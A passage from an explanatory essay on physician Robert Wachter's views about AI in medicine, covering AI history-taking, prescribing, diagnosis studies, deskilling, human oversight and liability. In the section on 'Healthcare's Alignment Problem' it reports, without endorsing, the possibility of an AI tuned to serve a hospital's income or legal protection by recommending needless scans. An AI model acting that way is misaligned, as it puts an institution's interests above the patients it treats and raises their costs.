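This is good evidence that AI can get a usable history from real patients, at least after clinic staff have screened out emergencies. The 90 percent may be too high, because the clinic sent AMIE's list to the doctors before the appointments and some may have adopted its suggestion. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE did somewhat better in those cases, though they may also have been easier.

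The Boston and Oxford results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of tools. Google's engineers designed AMIE to conduct an interview. It tracks what information is still missing and summarises the story for the patient to correct before it offers any diagnosis. This is close to the "doctor-like" tool that Wachter told Health Populi that patients would need. The Oxford participants used general chatbots and had to decide for themselves what to mention. In September 2026 Wachter agreed with Emanuel and Baker-Butler that AI would eventually be able to build an accurate case from a messy history, but he disagreed with them about how much work that would leave for doctors.

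### Treatment without a doctor

Wachter would also let AI treat some patients on its own, mainly because he sees no other way to repair primary care. He told Health Populi that a doctor would need 27 hours a day to provide only the recommended preventive care. That estimate actually covers all adult primary care, according to the notes for Lifers' podcast episode *Dr. Robert Wachter on why healthcare is finally ready* (2026). His argument still holds, because no doctor could do that much work in a day.

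About 17 percent of American adults have no primary care physician. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes one of them, Tammy MacDonald of Massachusetts, whose doctor died suddenly. She needed refills of her blood pressure medication and called ten practices. None was taking new patients, though some offered an appointment after a wait of up to two years.

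An AI that could renew a prescription would be immediately useful to someone in her position. Utah announced a partnership with Doctronic in January 2026 to let AI renew prescriptions. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* reports that Wachter has said publicly he would let AI renew his own Lipitor. The company has an interest in quoting him, but the remark fits what he says elsewhere. Renewals are a cautious place to begin because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the AI has to check whether anything has changed.

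Letting AI write the first prescription is a bigger step. Wachter's candidates are high blood pressure, high cholesterol and urinary tract infections. These are good choices because diagnosing them depends more on a measurement or laboratory test than on the patient's story, so the dispute over whether AI can draw out a history matters less. The Cedars-Sinai study gives some support for including urinary infections. Its reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations in 41 percent of visits for urinary symptoms and the doctors' in 9 percent, the AI's best result for any group of symptoms.

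He compares the change to the arrival of nurse practitioners. Thirty years ago people wondered how it would work for them to see patients, and now almost everyone accepts it. Nurse practitioners at the Boston clinic that tried AMIE treat patients without direct supervision by a doctor. But unlike an AI, a nurse practitioner can examine a patient and can lose their licence for bad care.

Wachter wants AI to be licensed much as doctors are. He proposed this in JAMA with Alon Bergman and Emanuel, his opponent over the Oxford trial. They argued that the rules for drugs and devices do not suit systems that keep changing, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. In his post on ChatGPT Health, Wachter lists what examiners would check for products aimed at patients, including training, scores on standardised tests, privacy protection and any bias from undisclosed conflicts of interest. He leaves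 open whether a product that passed would be formally certified or only get a seal of approval. A seal would be much weaker than a doctor's licence if companies could sell chatbots without one. The tests would also have to include conversations with laypeople, because the models in the Oxford trial did well on written cases and would have passed an exam made up of those.

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, opposes treatment without a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked who would want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. Wachter wouldn't want that either, but his proposal concerns cholesterol pills, so Whyte's example is no argument against it.

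### Who would get the machine?

Wachter expects poorer patients to get more of their care from AI. He predicted a two-tier system in *Will AI Rescue Primary Care?* (October 2025), and in Tradeoffs in March 2026 he compared it to airplane cabins. Everyone would have basic care, like a seat in coach, that was safe and generally effective but not very personal. AI would handle vaccinations and much chronic disease. People who could afford it would pay extra for a human.

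Dan Gorenstein, the host, asked whether people on low incomes would then have almost nothing but AI. Wachter called that "a reasonable guess", but said the present system promises everyone a human being and doesn't provide one, because people without good insurance often can't get an appointment and end up in the emergency room. He saw little wrong with richer people buying more personal attention if their clinical outcomes were perhaps no better.

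That condition is the weak point of the argument. Passengers in coach arrive as safely as those in first class because they share a pilot, but here the two groups would have different pilots. We also know little from existing studies about the patients who would be in coach. Participants in the Boston study needed English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's patient portal and a computer rather than a phone, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Reviewers in that study found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's, and an impractical or expensive plan does the most harm to patients with little money.

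AI could also repeat the unequal treatment in the records it learns from. Wachter told Tradeoffs about a study in Atlanta in which a white patient got more pain medicine than a Black patient with the same fracture. He would still bet that AI will be better than people at finding and reducing such biases, but he cited no evidence for this. The Cedars-Sinai sample was too small to check the AI for bias.

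Wachter's defence of the two-tier system works best for people like MacDonald, who have no doctor. It is weaker for poor patients who already see a doctor, because an insurer might use AI to replace those visits. The AI would then have to do at least as well as the patient's doctor to meet Wachter's own standard, which compares AI with the alternative.

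## How does he judge new models and products, and what does he think doctors will still be for?

Wachter approaches most products as a doctor who might use them. He judged ChatGPT Health, for example, by trying it on his own records. He writes less about the underlying models. On Bluesky between late August and early November 2025, Wachter (2025) announced essays on clinical reference tools, insurers' approvals, primary care and precision medicine, but did not discuss new versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini.

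Three of those essays have a question for a title and the answer in the subtitle. Two of the answers begin "Yes, But" and the third is "Eventually, But Not Yet". In a typical essay, on precision medicine (fitting treatment to a patient's genes and other characteristics), Wachter noted that people had been calling it "just around the corner" for more than 30 years. He thought AI could finally deliver it, but only if researchers got the biology right and doctors got software to help them use the results.

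### Insurers' approval and the contest over reference tools

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. In September 2025 Wachter wrote that everyone hates it, so he was surprised when Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, introduced a new version. He still thought AI could fix the process, but only if software that reviews the patient's chart replaced the current exchange of faxes.

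The Medicare programme was probably WISeR, which uses AI to help decide whether to pay for certain items and services. Officials say it will make payment timely and appropriate, and critics disagree, according to Undark (2026). In 2024 private Medicare plans reversed 81 percent of the denials that went to appeal. This suggests that plans refuse a lot of care they should cover, though the figure may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong, because people presumably appeal the ones they expect to overturn. An AI that reads the whole chart could prevent refusals caused by missing paperwork, but it could not stop an insurer from refusing care to save money, and it might make those refusals faster.

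Three weeks later Wachter wrote that OpenEvidence had "sprinted past UpToDate" to become the best AI tool for doctors treating patients. UpToDate is an older online reference that physicians write and revise, and its publisher had just responded with its own AI product. Wachter asked which body of knowledge should be medicine's "source of truth". An expert's article can be out of date or reflect one author's habits, while an AI summary of journal articles can give a weak trial too much weight. Only a test of both tools on the same clinical questions could show which problem is worse.

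By October 2026 he was more concerned with whose interests such tools would serve. In *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, Wachter (2026) says he uses OpenEvidence several times a day when treating hospital patients. It runs on his phone, outside UCSF's EHR, so it can recommend a test but cannot prepare the order. He expects those interests to matter more once such tools move into the EHR and their recommendations become the default.

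Wachter argues that most clinical decisions have several defensible answers, so choosing among them is a matter of values. He gives the example of a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no warning signs. Guidelines advise against an MRI, which is more likely to turn up a harmless abnormality than anything important. But an AI tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits, or to increase its income, might recommend the scan. He also sees a problem with an AI that serves only the patient and ignores cost. It would always recommend, for example, a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug that costs $250,000 a year and slows the disease by several months.

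He also writes that, on early evidence, AI is raising the cost of care, mainly because hospitals use it to document treatment in ways that bring higher payments. He links to a Reuters report in which Blue Cross insurers blame AI tools for nearly $1 billion in extra costs. The insurers have a stake in the dispute, but their complaint illustrates his point, since an AI can record a visit accurately and still benefit the hospital at the insurer's expense.

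### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Wachter has been blunter about diagnosis. In mid-2025 he wrote that Google's AMIE and a new system from Microsoft showed that AI "will beat physicians in diagnosis".

Microsoft's researchers had described their system, MAI-DxO, in a June 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an exercise in which a doctor or AI began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions or ordered tests, each with a price. A separate language model held the full case and released only the information requested. MAI-DxO made one language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging the favoured theory and watching the cost.

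On 56 of the cases, MAI-DxO was right about 80 percent of the time and practising doctors about 20 percent. Its tests also cost 19.1 percent less per case, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors would usually consult on a baffling case. The result fits Wachter's prediction but does not show how large the AI's lead would be over doctors working normally.

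Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. Someone who knew the answer wrote up each journal case, so the important facts are in it and agree with one another. The patient does not forget a medication, change her story or get sicker while waiting for a scan. Journals also choose cases because they are instructive, which favours a system that readily suggests rare diseases. In a clinic, such a system could send many healthy people for tests. Simulations also cannot show whether patients would live longer or feel better, because nobody receives treatment.

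### Deskilling

If AI does become the better diagnostician, doctors will rely on it and may lose the ability to work without it. Wachter's August 2025 essay, *Deskilling and Healthcare AI*, is about a study suggesting that this loss of skill, known as deskilling, can happen fast.

Budzyń and colleagues, writing in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out polyps during colonoscopies. To see whether the doctors' own skill had changed, they compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

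A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. They also did not follow patients to see whether more developed cancer.

A week after the essay, Wachter shared a New York Times article on deskilling that quoted him, and wrote that medicine had to consider whether it needed to prevent the loss of skills at all, as well as how. A doctor's ability to spot polyps unaided matters little if the AI is always running and detects more, unless the AI breaks down or the doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes.

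Medical schools face the same choice earlier in a doctor's career. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, an interview for the Association of American Medical Colleges, Wachter says students and teachers must ask what new things to learn and which old ones to drop. Unlike the Polish doctors, who had a skill to lose, a student who never learned to diagnose could never check the AI's work.

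### Does a doctor's check help?

In August 2026 Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the critics of the Oxford chatbot trial, argued in JAMA that doctors should not always check the AI. Their co-authors were the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. The four predicted that AI would be ready to work alone on "some, maybe many" of medicine's cognitive tasks by 2030, and that adding a doctor would often make the results worse. The American College of Physicians, like the American Medical Association, wants AI to support doctors' judgment rather than replace it.

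The arithmetic is the same as for a doctor taking advice from AI, but with the roles reversed. Here *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the doctor corrects, and *m* is the share of the AI's correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrules.

Suppose the doctor catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 3 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the doctor fixes 50 errors and adds 27, so patients benefit. If the AI is right in 990 cases, the doctor fixes 5 errors and adds about 30. With these figures, the doctor's review stops helping once the AI is right about 94 percent of the time. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel gave Southwick (2026) the more extreme example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. A doctor who caught its one error in 1,000 cases would still do net harm if they wrongly overruled two of the other 999 answers.

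The JAMA article relies on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. Working together improved the results when people were better than AI, but adding a person made them worse when AI was better. Most of the experiments were outside medicine, though at least 20 were in it. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This supports the weaker conclusion that the doctor adds nothing, not that the doctor does harm.

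Doctors can fail at checking in two opposite ways. They may overrule good advice because they distrust algorithms, which raises *m*. Medical Economics reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors may also accept bad advice through automation bias, which lowers *c*.

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a trial of automation bias in Lahore. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and access to an AI's suggestions. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of nerves and muscles. The researchers had planted an error in the AI's advice, which suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. Physicians who received wrong advice in three of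 the six cases averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received only accurate advice. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its answers.

The result shows that training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but it also gives some reason to keep doctors involved. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had good advice, the misled doctors still averaged about 62 percent on the other three, so they must have rejected or corrected much of the AI's advice. An AI working alone would have given the woman with drooping eyelids a diagnosis of ALS. But the trial's AI was wrong half the time, and the JAMA paper concerns AI that is rarely wrong.

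Some of the article's evidence comes from treating real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. But adjusting a dose to blood sugar readings is a narrow task with a clear target, and most of the article's evidence comes from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that its central claim "remains unproven". Ranji, who is at Wachter's university, urged caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, citing medicine's decades of experience with improving quality.

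Emanuel agrees that the AI needs more testing in real care. He told Southwick that a lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules was holding such studies back. He also said that hospitals would still need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. Deskilling is therefore a problem for his plan too, because doctors who no longer diagnose every day would have to take over during these emergencies.

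### The doorman

Wachter answered the article in a newsletter post, *On Straw Men and Doormen*, which uses an analogy popularised by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. A hotel's managers decide that the doorman's job is to open the door, so they replace him with an automatic door to save his wages. They then discover that he also hailed taxis, greeted regular guests by name, kept out troublemakers and made the hotel look worth its prices. In medicine, diagnosing and choosing a treatment are like opening the door, and a hospital that automates them may learn too late what else its doctors did.

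Wachter agreed with much of his opponents' case, including that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" when they intervene. But he pointed to the Oxford trial as a sign that patients cannot easily supply those facts. He also found the argument "too techno-optimistic" about everything doctors do beyond diagnosis and treatment, work he expects patients to keep valuing.

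On 2 September 2026 Wachter published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply and let them have the last word. They called the doorman analogy wonderful but inapplicable, because keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They wrote that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15 to 35 percent of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that specialists consider unsuitable for them. They compared keeping doctors in charge to letting people drive when a robotaxi would be safer.

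Their reply addresses a risk the analogy hides. A hotel that keeps an unnecessary doorman loses only his wages, whereas an unnecessary human check may harm patients' health. But 12 million is a count of errors, not deaths, and it doesn't show how many an AI would have avoided. Emanuel had told Southwick a week earlier that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

The reply also doesn't show that the doorman's other services are worthless. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reasonably ask whether what doctors contribute would outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping them involved. But hospitals might not have to choose between the two. A doctor could explain a diagnosis, examine the patient and stay with her through a bad night without the power to change the AI's conclusion. This becomes a problem when the doctor learns something in those conversations that should change the treatment,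 for example that the patient cannot afford the drug or would rather be at home than live a little longer. A study that scores answers against a guideline would count the doctor's change as an error.

Wachter's description of generative AI makes some of the doctor's other work look less secure. He told KevinMD (2026) that it was the first technology he had seen that essentially feels like talking with a human. Patients may decide that AI is enough for a cholesterol check, even if they want a person beside them when they have cancer. In May 2026, on KFF's *AI* (2026), he and the host, Chip Kahn, discussed whether future doctors would be "clinician curators" instead of diagnosticians.

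Both sides of this debate have ties to Curai Health. Neal Khosla runs it, Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, and Wachter has disclosed that he advises it. The Khoslas could profit if regulators let AI treat patients alone. Wachter was arguing against the head of a company he advises, which counts slightly in his favour. Wachter and Emanuel are friendly opponents. Emanuel endorsed *A Giant Leap*, and Wachter called him one of his heroes.

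### Who answers for the decision?

The doctor who checks the AI's answers also takes the blame for its mistakes. Recounting Michelle Mello's question about whether this is fair, Wachter described the doctor as the one "holding the bag". If she accepts a wrong answer, a patient's lawyer can ask why she trusted a machine, and if she overrules a correct one, the lawyer may be able to read the machine's advice from the record. An easy way to protect herself is to order another test, such as an MRI for the man with back pain.

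If AI worked without a doctor, patients it harmed would have to sue someone else. Emanuel accepts that AI will make mistakes and that nobody has settled who will be responsible for them. He also thinks people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. A company selling autonomous AI might therefore face more anger over each death than doctors do, even if its product caused fewer deaths.

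Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that responsibility for treatment should stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but they think only a human clinician can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a decision and answer for the result.

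Their argument is more convincing for treatment than it would be for diagnosis. Whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease is a question of fact, and if the AI answers it better, a doctor's approval doesn't make the answer safer. But there is no correct answer to whether several months' delay is worth the side effects and the cost. A doctor can help the patient decide if she has the time to talk and the authority to change the plan. But she may work for a hospital that earns money from the drug, and Wachter points out that doctors' interests differed from their patients' long before AI.
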